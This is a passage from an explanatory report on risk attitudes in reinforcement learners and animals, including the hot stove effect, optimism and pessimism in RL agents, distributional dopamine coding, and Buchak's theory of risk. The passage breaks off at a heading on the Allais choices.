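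A designer can also start with an objective and work back to a learning rule that produces it, changing only how the agent learns. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) weights each error by a smooth S-shaped function of its size and direction. When the quantity the agent is learning about follows a bell curve, the estimate settles exactly at the average plus β/2 times the variance, which is the entropic objective for that curve. With an average of 4, a variance of 4 and β = −0.5, the estimate settles at 3.

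*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that a learner can develop various risk preferences even with a single learning rate, if its internal response to reward is nonlinear. For example, if that response flattens for large rewards, wins produce smaller prediction errors than equally large losses.

### The hot stove effect

Now take a bird with one learning rate of 0.5 for all errors. It starts with accurate estimates of 4 for both options, tries the gamble first, and from then on picks whichever option has the higher estimate.

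1. If the gamble pays 2, the estimate falls to 3. The bird switches to the sure 4 and never learns that its estimate is too low.
2. If the gamble pays 6, the estimate rises to 5 and the bird tries again. A 2 now brings the estimate down to 3.5, and the bird switches.
3. After two wins the estimate is 5.5, and a 2 brings it down to 3.75, which is still enough to make the bird switch.

The bird stops gambling after its first bad result, no matter how many good results came before it. Half of all birds stop after one try, and only about 3% are still gambling after five. The final estimates of the gamble average about 3.33 across a large flock, even though each bird learned equally from good and bad results.

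These birds lose nothing by switching, because both options average 4. But suppose the gamble gave 2 or 7, an average of 4.5. Two bad results in a row would always push the estimate below 4, and a bird that kept gambling would sooner or later get them. It would then choose the worse option permanently.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit even on a cold one. They offered it as an explanation of caution that doesn't rely on a trait such as risk aversion. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that a learner keeps trying options it overrates and so discovers its mistake, but avoids options it underrates and so doesn't. This happens even though the learner's rule for correcting its estimates treats both kinds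 of error alike.

In the simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, this kind of caution is strongest in learners that give recent results a lot of weight, or that nearly always choose the option with the higher estimate. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, it also matters whether the learner finds out what the option it passed up would have yielded. If the flock could watch other birds gamble, its estimates would recover to around 4, but the asymmetric learner would still value the gamble at about 3 after years of watching.

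An experiment by Niv and colleagues partly separated the two explanations. According to *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, 16 people chose among options that included a sure 20 cents and an even chance of 0 or 40 cents. On some trials they had to take the only option offered, so nobody could avoid the gamble completely. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reports that a model with unequal learning rates fitted the choices best, and that the more cautious participants learned relatively more from disappointments. The forced trials weaken the hot stove explanation but don't rule it out, because Denrell shows that a similar bias can arise even when learners keep sampling a bad-looking option, but less often.

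### Chance and ignorance

The hot stove bird has too little data, whereas the asymmetric learner can have unlimited data. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance in the world *aleatoric* and uncertainty from a lack of data *epistemic*. The two can look the same in a single choice. Suppose one patch yields 2 or 6 with equal probability on each visit. Another always yields the same amount, but the bird doesn't know whether it is 2 or 6 and thinks each equally likely. As far as the bird knows, either patch has an even chance of yielding 2 or 6 on the next visit.

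Over ten visits, the random and unknown patches have very different expected totals. A risk-neutral bird expects 40 units from the random patch, the same as from taking the sure 4 every time. The unknown patch has an even chance of giving 6 on every visit, in which case the bird collects 60. Otherwise the bird gets 2 once, takes the sure 4 for the other nine visits and collects 38. The average is 49, so the bird should try the unknown patch even though it has no liking for risk.

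An agent can also have an attitude to its own ignorance. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020) apply a utility function to the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. A designer can change that function to make the agent more or less cautious. Such an agent might avoid the unknown patch but accept the random one.

### Optimism and pessimism as techniques

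Designers often make agents optimistic or pessimistic about unfamiliar options to help them learn. To encourage exploration, a designer can increase an option's estimated value by a bonus that shrinks with experience, such as 3/√n after n tries. A bird that has tried the gamble once and got 2 then scores it at 2 + 3 = 5. If it has had the sure 4 a hundred times, it scores that at 4 + 0.3 = 4.3. So it tries the gamble again and escapes the hot stove trap.

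Pessimism is useful when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't test its conclusions. Suppose the records contain a hundred helpings of the sure 4 and a single gamble that paid 6. An agent that chooses by the averages will gamble, and no later result will correct it during training. The option with the highest estimate is often one whose recorded results were unusually good by chance. Subtracting 3/√n from each average instead of adding it gives the gamble a score of 3 and the sure option 3.7, so the agent takes the sure 4. With ten thousand records of each, and gambles that averaged 4, both would score 3.97 and the agent would be indifferent. More data removes this agent's caution, but it would only bring the asymmetric learner's estimate closer to 3.

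Agents that still collect data can need pessimism too, because the highest of several noisy value estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are each worth 4, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 3 or 5. The higher estimate averages 4.5, and backups pass that error on to earlier states. A common remedy is to train two value models and use the lower estimate. Nauman and Cygan (2024), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, treat this as one case of a general rule that scores an action by the models' average estimate plus some multiple of their disagreement. If the two models estimate an action's value at 3 and 5, the average is 4 and the disagreement (half the gap) is 1. A multiplier of −1 then gives a pessimistic score of 3, and +1 gives an optimistic score of 5.

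Their own agent uses an optimistic policy to gather experience and a pessimistic one to supply the targets for learning and to do the task when performance is measured. On simulated walking and object-handling tasks, the agent learned faster and performed better in the end than the methods they compared it with. It would be odd to conclude that it ultimately wants both risk and safety.

Nauman and Cygan show that such scores approximately maximise an exponential utility, so they have the same mathematical form as an ordinary risk attitude. But the utility applies to the spread of the models' estimates, not the spread of returns. If both models correctly value the gamble at 4, the optimistic and pessimistic policies are both indifferent between it and the sure 4.

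This separation can break down in practice. Suppose two models learn about the gamble from separate tries, each with a fixed learning rate of 0.1. Their estimates keep fluctuating around 4, and the lower of the two estimates is about 3.74 on average. For the sure 4, both models settle at 4. Taking the lower estimate, which was meant to make the agent cautious about what it doesn't know, then also makes it cautious about chance. This caution fades only if the learning rates also shrink.

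### Optimism in groups of learners

Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, model how optimism affects groups as well as individuals. Each agent represents its returns as probabilities on a grid of 29 values. It multiplies the probabilities of returns at or above the current state's average by a weight w, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and uses them to average the returns. With w = ⅓, it values the running gamble at (2 + ⅓ × 6) ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 3. Bergerot and colleagues prove that in a choice between two options with two payoffs each, w has the same long-run effect as the ratio of the learning rates for positive and negative errors.

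In one test, both options paid +1 or −1. In a poor environment they paid +1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and optimistic agents picked the better option more often than neutral ones. In a rich environment the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.7, and pessimistic agents did better. In the poor environment, a neutral agent values the options at −0.4 and −0.8, a gap of 0.4. With w = 5, close to the best setting there, the values are about 0.36 and −0.29, a gap of about 0.65. The agents choose somewhat randomly but favour higher values, so a wider gap means fewer mistakes. An agent could therefore benefit from optimism here without any taste for risk.

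Optimism can also help agents cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, a standard coordination game, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 2 and the other gets 1. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, both actions average 0.5. An optimist with w = 4 values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 0.8, while a pessimist with w = ¼ values cooperating at −1 and defecting at 0.2. Pairs of optimists that started by cooperating half the time therefore learned to cooperate fully, and pairs of pessimists learned to defect. Optimism made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

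The last test added a longer-term danger. The risky action gave a reward of 1, twice that of the safe action, but had a 20% chance of leading to a barren state that was slow to recover. As expected, optimistic agents tended to choose the risky action. But even neutral agents could settle on either action, depending on where they started, and at some discount factors they tended towards the risky action even though they estimated a higher value for always playing safe. Bergerot and colleagues attribute the dependence on starting points to the way the agents divide returns into a limited number of bins, since agents without bins did not show it. An apparently stable preference for risk can therefore come from a coarse representation of returns.

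In this model, the agent learns a distribution that is unbiased apart from the binning, and optimism affects only how it evaluates that distribution. Bergerot and colleagues expect that, in tasks with several states, this will produce different behaviour from unequal learning rates. They leave open which of the two happens in the brain.

### Does a learned attitude count as unwanted?

One might argue that an attitude produced by a learning rule can't be something the agent wants, because learning is how an agent finds out about the world. This argument works well for the hot stove bird, which turns down the gamble because its estimate is mistaken and would change its choice given better evidence. It also works for exploration bonuses, which help the agent find out what is worth having.

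The inference is weaker for unequal learning rates, because the origin of an attitude doesn't show whether it is part of what an agent ultimately wants. A child who practises the piano to please a parent may come to love playing for its own sake. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* studies how evolution could shape unequal learning rates. Even if those rates evolved because cautious animals survived, that wouldn't show whether the animals value caution for its own sake. People presumably evolved a taste for sugar because it helped them survive, and they still want sweetness for its own sake.

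A designer may also choose unequal rates because she wants a cautious agent. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) makes the expectile the objective. Mahajan and Seymour class unequal responses to prediction errors, like CVaR, as a change in what an agent optimises. On that view, the average was never the asymmetric learner's target, so missing it isn't an error. Economists also use the same formula to describe a preference.

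However, it doesn't follow that the *agent* wants caution. Suppose two engineers write identical programs with rates of 1 to 3, one because she wants a careful robot and the other because he mistyped a number. The robots will have the same rewards and estimates and make the same choices. Some philosophers think an internal state's purpose depends on its history, and they could say that only the first robot aims at caution. It seems more natural to say that the engineers, but not the robots, wanted different things.

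A better reason to doubt that the simple asymmetric learner wants safety for its own sake is that it stores only one number for each option. Once it has learned, it represents the gamble and a sure 3 in the same way, with nothing to mark which is risky. This may not matter if wanting is just a disposition to choose, but on most other views an agent has to be able to represent what it wants. A group of learners with different values of τ does represent the difference, since their estimates agree about the sure 3 and disagree about the gamble. An agent that used this disagreement to choose would at least have the means to care about risk.

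## Do dopamine neurons encode reward distributions, and does that code drive risky choice?

Mouse *dopamine neurons*, the brain cells that release dopamine, appear to learn with different degrees of optimism. Cells further along the same circuit respond differently to a sure reward of 4 and an even chance of 2 or 6. But the experiments that found these cells did not have the mice choose between a safe option and a risky one. Other experiments that did measure risky choice suggest it has several sources.

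### One error signal or many

Dopamine neurons fire at a low, fairly steady rate when nothing much is happening. On the standard account, departures from this baseline signal a reward prediction error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes how the neurons fire faster when a reward is better than predicted, stay at baseline when it is fully predicted, and fire more slowly when it is worse. If a reward is late, firing dips when the reward was due and rises when it arrives. The signal goes to several brain areas, mainly the striatum, which is thought to use it to correct its value estimates.

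On this account, the neurons all carry the same signal. Once an animal has learned about the running gamble, every neuron should compare the reward with the same prediction, 4. If the experimenter then delivers exactly 4 on one trial, every neuron should stay at its baseline.

On the distributional account, each neuron has its own prediction, because each responds more strongly to errors in one direction. Suppose a pessimistic neuron multiplies positive errors by ¼ and negative errors by ¾, and an optimistic neuron does the reverse. After training on the gamble, their predictions settle at 3 and 5, and they respond as follows:

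| Neuron | Prediction | Response to 2 | Response to 4 | Response to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 3 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Neutral | 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

The same reward of size 4 can raise one neuron's response and lower another's. A neuron's *reversal point* is the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a rise. The distributional account predicts that reversal points differ between neurons, and that neurons with high reversal points respond more steeply to rewards above that point than to rewards below it.

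### Forty neurons and seven drops of water

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested these predictions on other researchers' existing recordings from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. The original experimenters had altered the dopamine neurons to fire in response to blue light, to distinguish them from neighbouring cells.

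In one task, a mouse received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 μL. The average was about 5.6 μL, so a drop of 5 μL was close to what a standard learner would expect. Of 40 dopamine neurons, 13 fired clearly above baseline after that drop and 10 clearly below. Differences between animals can't fully explain this split, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above baseline and 5 below. Random noise can't fully explain it either, because when Dabney and colleagues estimated each neuron's reversal point twice, from separate halves of the trials, the two estimates correlated at 0.58.

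The researchers then measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed above and below its reversal point. As predicted, neurons with relatively steep responses above that point had higher reversal points. The two measurements came from different trials, so a chance error in one could not create the correlation. The correlation also held within the best-recorded mouse.

On average, the positive slope was 48% of the sum of the two slopes, where 50% would be perfectly balanced. A mouse that simply averaged predictions with that balance would value the gamble in the running example at about 3.92. Neurons can therefore vary widely in optimism even when the animal is almost risk-neutral.

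A second task used odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a fixed drop of water. On the standard account, every neuron's response to the 50% odour should fall at the same point between its responses to the other two. In 10 of 31 neurons, the 50% response was significantly closer to the 90% response than it was in the average neuron, and in 9 it was significantly closer to the 10% response. Chance would produce about three such neurons. Most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions, but two findings suggest that the variation didn't just come from mice being more hopeful on some days. How much a mouse licked in anticipation didn't predict whether the neuron recorded that day was optimistic, and four neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed from each other.

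Finally, Dabney and colleagues treated the reversal points and slopes as a set of expectiles and searched for the reward distribution that fitted them best. The result had several peaks in roughly the right places. For the three odours, the best-fitting reward probabilities were close to the true ones. This shows that the neurons carry enough information for a researcher to recover the distribution computationally, but not that any part of the mouse's brain does something similar. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* doubts that the brain works this way because the search is so complicated.

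### A sure 4 and a gamble in the striatum

If the striatum learns from these dopamine signals, it should also contain information about the spread of rewards. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, using almost the same example that runs through this report. They trained thirsty mice on six odours: two predicted nothing, two predicted 4 μL of water, and two predicted an even chance of 2 or 6 μL. Using two odours for each prediction let the researchers distinguish a response to the reward distribution from a response to a particular smell.

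In the paper's 2024 preprint, the researchers recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice and focused on the last second before the water arrived. The neurons' combined activity differed most between odours that predicted water and odours that didn't. It also differed, though less, between the fixed odours and the variable ones. Activity for the two variable odours was more alike than activity for a variable odour and a fixed one. A program trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour also did better than chance on the other pair, so the neurons encoded something general about the variable rewards.

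The information was spread across the population of neurons. Lowet and colleagues found fewer individual neurons whose firing tracked variance than responses to particular smells alone would produce. The code was strongest in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower striatum.

To test whether dopamine was necessary, the researchers injected one side of the brain before training with a toxin that killed many of the dopamine neurons supplying the region being studied. In five mice, they later compared the damaged side with the healthy one. Activity on the damaged side separated water from no water just as well, but separated fixed from variable rewards less well. Dopamine might therefore matter more for learning about the spread of rewards than about their average. However, the experiment doesn't show that averages can be learned without dopamine, because some dopamine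 neurons survived and information about average reward could have reached the damaged side from elsewhere in the brain.

The damage also made it harder to decode which odour the mouse was smelling, mainly because neural activity for odours that predicted fixed and variable rewards became more alike. Similarly, one explanation for why distributional learning helps artificial networks is that it trains them to distinguish situations with the same average reward.

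### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

The striatum has two main types of output neuron, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. Connections onto D1 cells mostly strengthen when reward is better than expected, and those onto D2 cells when it is worse. Lowet and colleagues proposed that D1 cells therefore learn optimistic predictions and D2 cells pessimistic ones. In their model, D2 cells also fire less when they predict more reward.

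In the running example, an optimistic cell might value the gamble at 5, the sure 4 at 4 and nothing at 0. The model therefore predicts that the cell's responses to the gamble and to nothing will differ more than its responses to the sure 4 and to nothing. It predicts the opposite pattern for a pessimistic cell that values the gamble at 3. The researchers imaged 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells, each type in four mice, and found both patterns in the cells where the model predicted them.

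Lowet and colleagues also used light to excite or inhibit each type of cell in the two seconds between the odour and the water. Inhibiting D2 cells, for instance, made mice lick more in anticipation, and sometimes the increase was larger for odours that predicted water than for those that didn't. Of the models they compared, the one with optimistic D1 and pessimistic D2 cells best matched the changes in licking, as did a near-identical version based on quantiles.

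These experiments show that the cells influence how much a mouse seems to expect, but not that they give it a risk attitude. To predict licking, the model takes a plain average of the optimistic and pessimistic predictions, so it uses its distribution much as C51 does. Changing one group of predictions changes the average, and the mouse licks more or less.

### What licking can't show

In Lowet and colleagues' experiment, the mice licked about equally for the fixed and variable odours before the water arrived. Their face movements, whisking, pupil size and running didn't reliably distinguish the two either, so the difference in the striatum was unlikely to reflect movement or a preference for one option. The mice encoded the spread of the rewards without showing any measured risk preference.

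Equal licking doesn't prove that the mice were indifferent. A mouse never had to give up the sure 4 to get the gamble, so it could lick for both. Some water also followed both odours every time, so a mouse could have reason to lick for both even if it preferred one. And a preference may be too weak to affect licking but strong enough to decide a choice between two options. A choice test would have to offer both options together and vary the sure amount until the mouse switched.

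The mice could also care about the spread only in some circumstances. In Harvard MCB's *How Brains (and AI) Use Variability in Rewards to Bolster Learning*, Lowet and Naoshige Uchida raise the possibility, for future research, that stress, hunger, drugs or illness might bias risky choices by acting on the distributional code.

### Similar neurons in monkeys

Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found a similar pattern outside the dopamine system. They reanalysed recordings made while two macaques chose between pictures that signalled different probabilities of the same reward. The recordings came from the *anterior cingulate cortex*, an area at the front of the brain involved in learning and decisions. The activity of 41 of the 213 neurons resembled prediction errors, and these neurons' reversal points differed consistently.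 Neurons that responded relatively strongly to good news again tended to have higher reversal points, with a correlation of 0.41. A neuron's optimism also carried over from one set of pictures to another, so it didn't depend on how a particular picture looked.

Muller and colleagues defined the reversal point differently from the mouse work. Many cortical neurons fire above baseline for every reward cue, so they compared each neuron's responses with its average response instead of its baseline. This measure captures the curve in a neuron's response to value, and only indirectly what the neuron predicts. They found no consistent differences in two neighbouring areas, though few neurons there signalled prediction errors.

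A second set of recordings tested learning in two other macaques, which had to keep updating their estimates because the value of each picture changed every five to nine trials. A pessimistic neuron's prediction should drop quickly after a worse-than-expected outcome and recover slowly after a better-than-expected one. Muller and colleagues fitted models with and without this asymmetry to 94 neurons, and the best-fitting model included both unequal responses to errors and unequal learning rates. This is more direct evidence for the asymmetric learner's mechanism than a static measurement of reversal points.

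The monkeys in the first experiment chose the more likely reward 98% of the time. We can't tell from this whether they liked or disliked risk, because any risk attitude considered so far would favour a 90% chance of some juice over a 70% chance of the same juice.

### A map of when as well as how much

Margarida Sousa and colleagues asked whether dopamine neurons also carry information about *when* rewards will come. The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice. In *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the thesis behind the paper, Sousa reports that these neurons differed in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards and in how they responded to different amounts.

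An example with two discount factors shows why this helps. Suppose a reward of 4 is three steps away. A neuron with γ = 0.9 values it at about 2.9, and one with γ = 0.5 values it at 0.5. Both would value an immediate reward of 2.9 at 2.9. The first neuron's response would be about the same in both situations, but the two neurons' responses together distinguish them. Sousa and colleagues reconstructed a map of the probable sizes and times of the coming reward from 450 milliseconds of neural activity after an odour. The decoded times also correlated with when the mice began to lick.

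Here the information in the neurons is related to the mice's behaviour, but only to its timing. In simulations of a foraging animal, Sousa represented different levels of hunger by applying different utility functions to one learned map. The simulated animal could change its preferences at once without relearning its surroundings. In the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), Sousa suggests that a hungry mouse might favour quick, small rewards and a well-fed one might wait for something better, with both using the same map. If real mice work this way, their risk attitudes come from the weights they apply to the map, not from the map itself.

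### Could a simpler code explain the results?

Neurons could also have different reversal points if each carried the same prediction error plus its own constant bias. A neuron with a strong upward bias would fire more even after a disappointing reward, so it would look pessimistic. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, found such an upward shift in one part of the mouse striatum, where dopamine signals didn't dip after disappointments, though a single kind of prediction error explained most of what they saw in three regions. When Dabney and colleagues simulated neurons with constant biases, those with relatively steep responses to better-than-expected rewards had *lower* reversal points, the opposite of what they found in real neurons.

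*Normalised coding* is a more serious rival. Many neurons respond to a signal relative to some reference level, so that their response first steepens and then flattens as the signal grows. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* represents a reward R as

U(R) = R² / (σ² + R²),

where σ sets the point at which the response reaches half its maximum. The learner then corrects its estimate of U with a single learning rate for good and bad surprises.

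Suppose a neuron has σ = 2 and learns about the running gamble. It represents 2 as 0.5 and 6 as 0.9, so its estimate settles at 0.7. A reward of about 3.06 produces 0.7, so that is the neuron's reversal point. Its response changes almost three times as steeply below that point as above it. A researcher who assumed that the neuron represents rewards on a linear scale would mistake it for the asymmetric learner. With σ = 10, the reversal point would be about 4.23, and the neuron would look slightly optimistic. In the paper's simulations, 40 such learners with different values of σ reproduced the spread of reversal points, their correlation with the slopes and even the decoding.

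The paper presents normalisation as a mechanism for distributional coding, not as a refutation of it. The simulated neurons still carry information about the distribution, but it comes from differences in how their responses curve with reward. No neuron learns faster from negative prediction errors than from positive ones. On this account, the asymmetry that might underlie a risk attitude lies in how the brain represents rewards rather than in the learning rule.

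Muller and colleagues agree that normalisation could explain how distributional coding arises. Their second experiment is still hard to reconcile with a version that has only one learning rate, because such a learner corrects the same fraction of its error whether a reward is better or worse than predicted, unlike a neuron that lowers its prediction quickly and raises it slowly. The evidence isn't conclusive, since models that assume a linear reward scale can find unequal learning rates where there are none. But Muller and colleagues also found differences between neurons in measures of asymmetric learning taken directly from the recordings rather than from the fitted model.

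Another explanation, *efficient coding*, is that neurons divide up their limited range of firing rates so that together they can distinguish the rewards that are common in the animal's surroundings. They would then have different reversal points even if the brain never used those points to represent probabilities. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that some accounts of the dopamine data question whether a code for reward probabilities exists at all.

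Sousa treats efficient coding as part of the distributional account. When she removed the shortest or longest delay from the task, the neurons changed how steeply they discounted, in line with efficient coding. The Champalimaud Foundation reports that optimistic neurons stayed more optimistic than the others even as their responses adapted. This finding doesn't distinguish the normalised model from Dabney and colleagues' model, because both predict that neurons keep their order of optimism. The normalised model also predicts that the amount of asymmetry in each neuron changes with the size of the rewards on offer.

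Lowet and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the striatum carries some information about the spread of rewards. But a group of normalised learners would carry it too, because their neurons would value a gamble differently while agreeing on a sure reward. The neuron with σ = 2 values the gamble the same as a sure 3.06, and the one with σ = 10 values it the same as a sure 4.23, but both value a sure 4 at 4. The remaining dispute is mostly about how the information gets to the striatum and whether the animal uses it.

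### Monkeys that gamble for small sips

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured risky choices and dopamine responses in the same two monkeys. The monkeys chose repeatedly between a sure amount of juice and an even gamble between two amounts. The researchers adjusted the sure amount until a monkey was indifferent, which let them work out a utility curve for juice. On one day, a monkey valued an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml at 0.76 ml, more than the gamble's average of 0.65 ml.

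Both monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. They valued a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml at more than its average, and a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml at less. The utility curve therefore rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. It predicted the monkeys' choices in 12 gambles that Stauffer and colleagues hadn't used to build it.

They then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. In each of three gambles, the better outcome was 0.15 ml above the average. If the neurons encoded errors in millilitres, they should have responded equally to all three better outcomes. Instead, they responded about twice as strongly to the one in the middle gamble, which paid either 0.5 or 0.8 ml, where the utility curve was steepest. Responses to the worse outcomes didn't show the same relationship across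 the whole group of neurons, perhaps because firing rates have little room to fall.

The change from seeking to avoiding risk rules out two simple explanations, because all these gambles had even odds. An agent that values juice linearly and gives a probability of ½ some fixed weight could not value the small gamble above its average payout and the large one below. Neither could a learner that weights good and bad surprises unequally but in a fixed ratio. A curved response to juice amounts can produce both preferences, and the neurons' responses to the juice itself, when no uncertainty remained, followed the same curve.

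This experiment favours explaining the monkeys' risk attitudes by what they want, but they want juice rather than risk or safety. They seem to care more about an extra 0.3 ml in the middle of the range than at either end, and their attitude to gambles follows from that. As with Hansson's gambler and his book, the explanation doesn't require any feelings about risk. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* takes such findings to show that dopamine measures reward in units of subjective value. Someone who treats the reward signal only as evidence about what is good for the animal could still say that the curve is a distortion in that evidence.

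Normalised coding predicts this pattern because its response to reward is also steep in the middle and flatter at both ends. But a code that continually adjusted to the average reward should have produced the full S-shape over any range of amounts. When Stauffer and colleagues tested only amounts up to 0.5 ml, they found just the first, risk-seeking part of the curve.

### People who learn more from disappointment

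The experiment by Niv and colleagues described earlier, in which more cautious people learned more from disappointments, is the best human evidence for estimation. Mahajan and Seymour add that the researchers also scanned participants' brains. Signals in the nucleus accumbens followed prediction errors, and the researchers could use them to infer the value a person had learned for each option. These values were closely related to the person's choices. The caution therefore seems to be present in the learned values, before any choice rule is applied.

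The normalised model explains choices in the same task differently. With σ = 20, it values the sure 20 cents at 0.5 and the even chance of 0 or 40 cents at only 0.4, the average of 0 and 0.8. With σ = 60, the values are 0.1 and about 0.15, so the gamble is worth more. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* simulated 50 such agents and fitted the usual model to their choices. In those fits, the cautious agents appeared to learn faster from disappointments, although every agent had a single learning rate.

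If that were true of the human participants, their caution would come from how they value money, not how they learn. But Niv and colleagues had also tried a model with a curved utility for money, and it fitted the choices less well than unequal learning rates did. For now, estimation explains this experiment better. That conclusion rests on comparing models, though, and a brain scan is too coarse to show whether the asymmetry arises in individual dopamine neurons or in the cells that receive their signals.

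Some human brain signals seem to track risk directly. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to rate cues and outcomes. They found that activity in the *anterior insula*, a fold deep in the cortex, followed errors in the participants' predictions of risk. An agent that wants safety for its own sake presumably has to represent risk, and people may do so in this region. However, the participants did not choose between gambles, so the result shows that people track risk but not whether they want less of it.

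### Changing a rat's choice with light

The closest thing to a causal link between these circuits and risky choice comes from rats. Kelly Zalocusky and colleagues (2016), in *Nucleus accumbens D2R cells signal prior outcomes and control risky decision-making*, let rats choose between a lever with a constant reward and one that usually gave less but sometimes much more. Most rats preferred the constant reward, but a minority preferred the gamble. While a rat was deciding, its D2 cells were more active if a recent gamble had turned out badly, and higher activity predicted a safe choice. Stimulating those cells with light during the decision immediately made rats that usually gambled cautious.

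This effect may be related to the pessimistic D2 cells that Lowet and colleagues found in mice. Exciting the cells that represent the bad end of the distribution might make an animal give that end more weight, as changing the risk measure would in a distributional agent. This would favour treating the risk attitude as strategy, since the rat's experience of the levers and its liking for sugar would be the same before and after. The speed of the effect also supports this reading, because a new learning rule would take many trials to change a rat's estimates.

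But the natural signal that the light imitated tracked recent bad outcomes rather than spread. The stimulation may have acted like a false memory of a loss, which would briefly lower the rat's estimate of the gamble and make it behave like the hot stove bird. The experiment can't separate these two readings. It does count against the idea that the rats' taste for gambling was a fixed end, because a fixed end probably wouldn't disappear with a flash of light and return a second later.

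Theories of the striatum suggest that dopamine could both help encode reward distributions and influence risky choice. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes a model in which the D1 and D2 pathways together learn an action's average reward and the spread of its rewards. In *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) used a theory of this kind to predict that people become more willing to take risks after a pleasant surprise and less willing after a disappointment. They tested this in a task where people chose between options with uncertain payoffs. A preference that shifts with the latest surprise looks more like a change in how the brain uses what it has learned than a lasting desire for risk or safety.

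Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues' mice also had to choose between two spouts, using a mixture of two odours to judge which would give water. One spout gave large or medium drops and the other gave medium or small ones, so favouring the first spout when the odour was ambiguous earned more water. The mice favoured it, but by less than would have earned them the most water. Their average bias was about halfway between that optimum and the bias that would have made their rewards least variable relative to the average reward. The shortfall may partly reflect caution, but it could just as well reflect imprecision, since the mice still collected most of the extra water available.

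### Hungry juncos

In *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences*, Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam (1980) gave yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds preferred the constant option when they were getting enough food to meet their daily needs, but the variable one when the researchers kept them so short of food that the average would not be enough. Later attempts to find the same reversal in other animals have had mixed results.

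The hungry bird described at the start, which needs 3 units to live through the night, is safer with the sure 4. If it needed 5, it would die if it took the sure 4 but survive half the time if it gambled. A bird that maximizes its chance of survival should then switch to the gamble, as the juncos did.

This explanation doesn't require a desire for safety, a risk function like Buchak's, or mistaken estimates. A junco could know exactly how many seeds to expect from each option and still change its preference with its hunger. It could even use the same learned distribution throughout, as Sousa's simulated forager does. Its risk attitude would be a means to an end, and so strategic in the everyday sense but not in Buchak's.

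The junco doesn't have to understand any of this, because natural selection could have produced birds that find variable food more attractive when they are starving. But not every reward that depends on hunger would produce this preference. The bird described earlier, whose drive is the square of its food shortfall, still prefers the sure 4 when it is 20 units short, because the gamble reduces its drive by 140 on average and the sure 4 reduces it by 144. To reverse its preference, a bird needs a reward or a choice rule that treats reaching some minimum as especially important.

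## Is a risk attitude a way of pursuing ends?

A hungry junco's ends and the probabilities it faces are enough to explain why it gambles for seeds. Lara Buchak argues that ends and probabilities often don't determine a choice, and that a risk attitude is how an agent settles it. Her theory is a rival to expected utility theory, in which ends and probabilities are enough to determine the choice.

### Two reasons to refuse a bet

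In expected utility theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest average utility. If such an agent prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100, the first $50 must add more utility than the second. Conversely, an agent who gains less utility from each extra dollar never values a gamble above its average payout. So in this theory, being risk-averse about money is the same thing as having diminishing marginal utility of money.

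Buchak objects that people can refuse the coin toss for two different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory represents both of them with a curved utility function.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what utility is. On the *realist* view, it measures how strongly the agent already values each outcome, which we could in principle find out without looking at choices between gambles. A realist should say that the curve misdescribes Bob. On the *constructivist* view, which Buchak thinks is more common among philosophers today, utility is whatever quantity the agent's preferences maximise on average. It summarises those preferences and need not match anything in the agent's mind. Since Alice and Bob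 have made the same choice, a constructivist has no reason yet to distinguish between them.

But a utility function that fits one choice also makes predictions about others, and some of those predictions fail.

### The Allais choices

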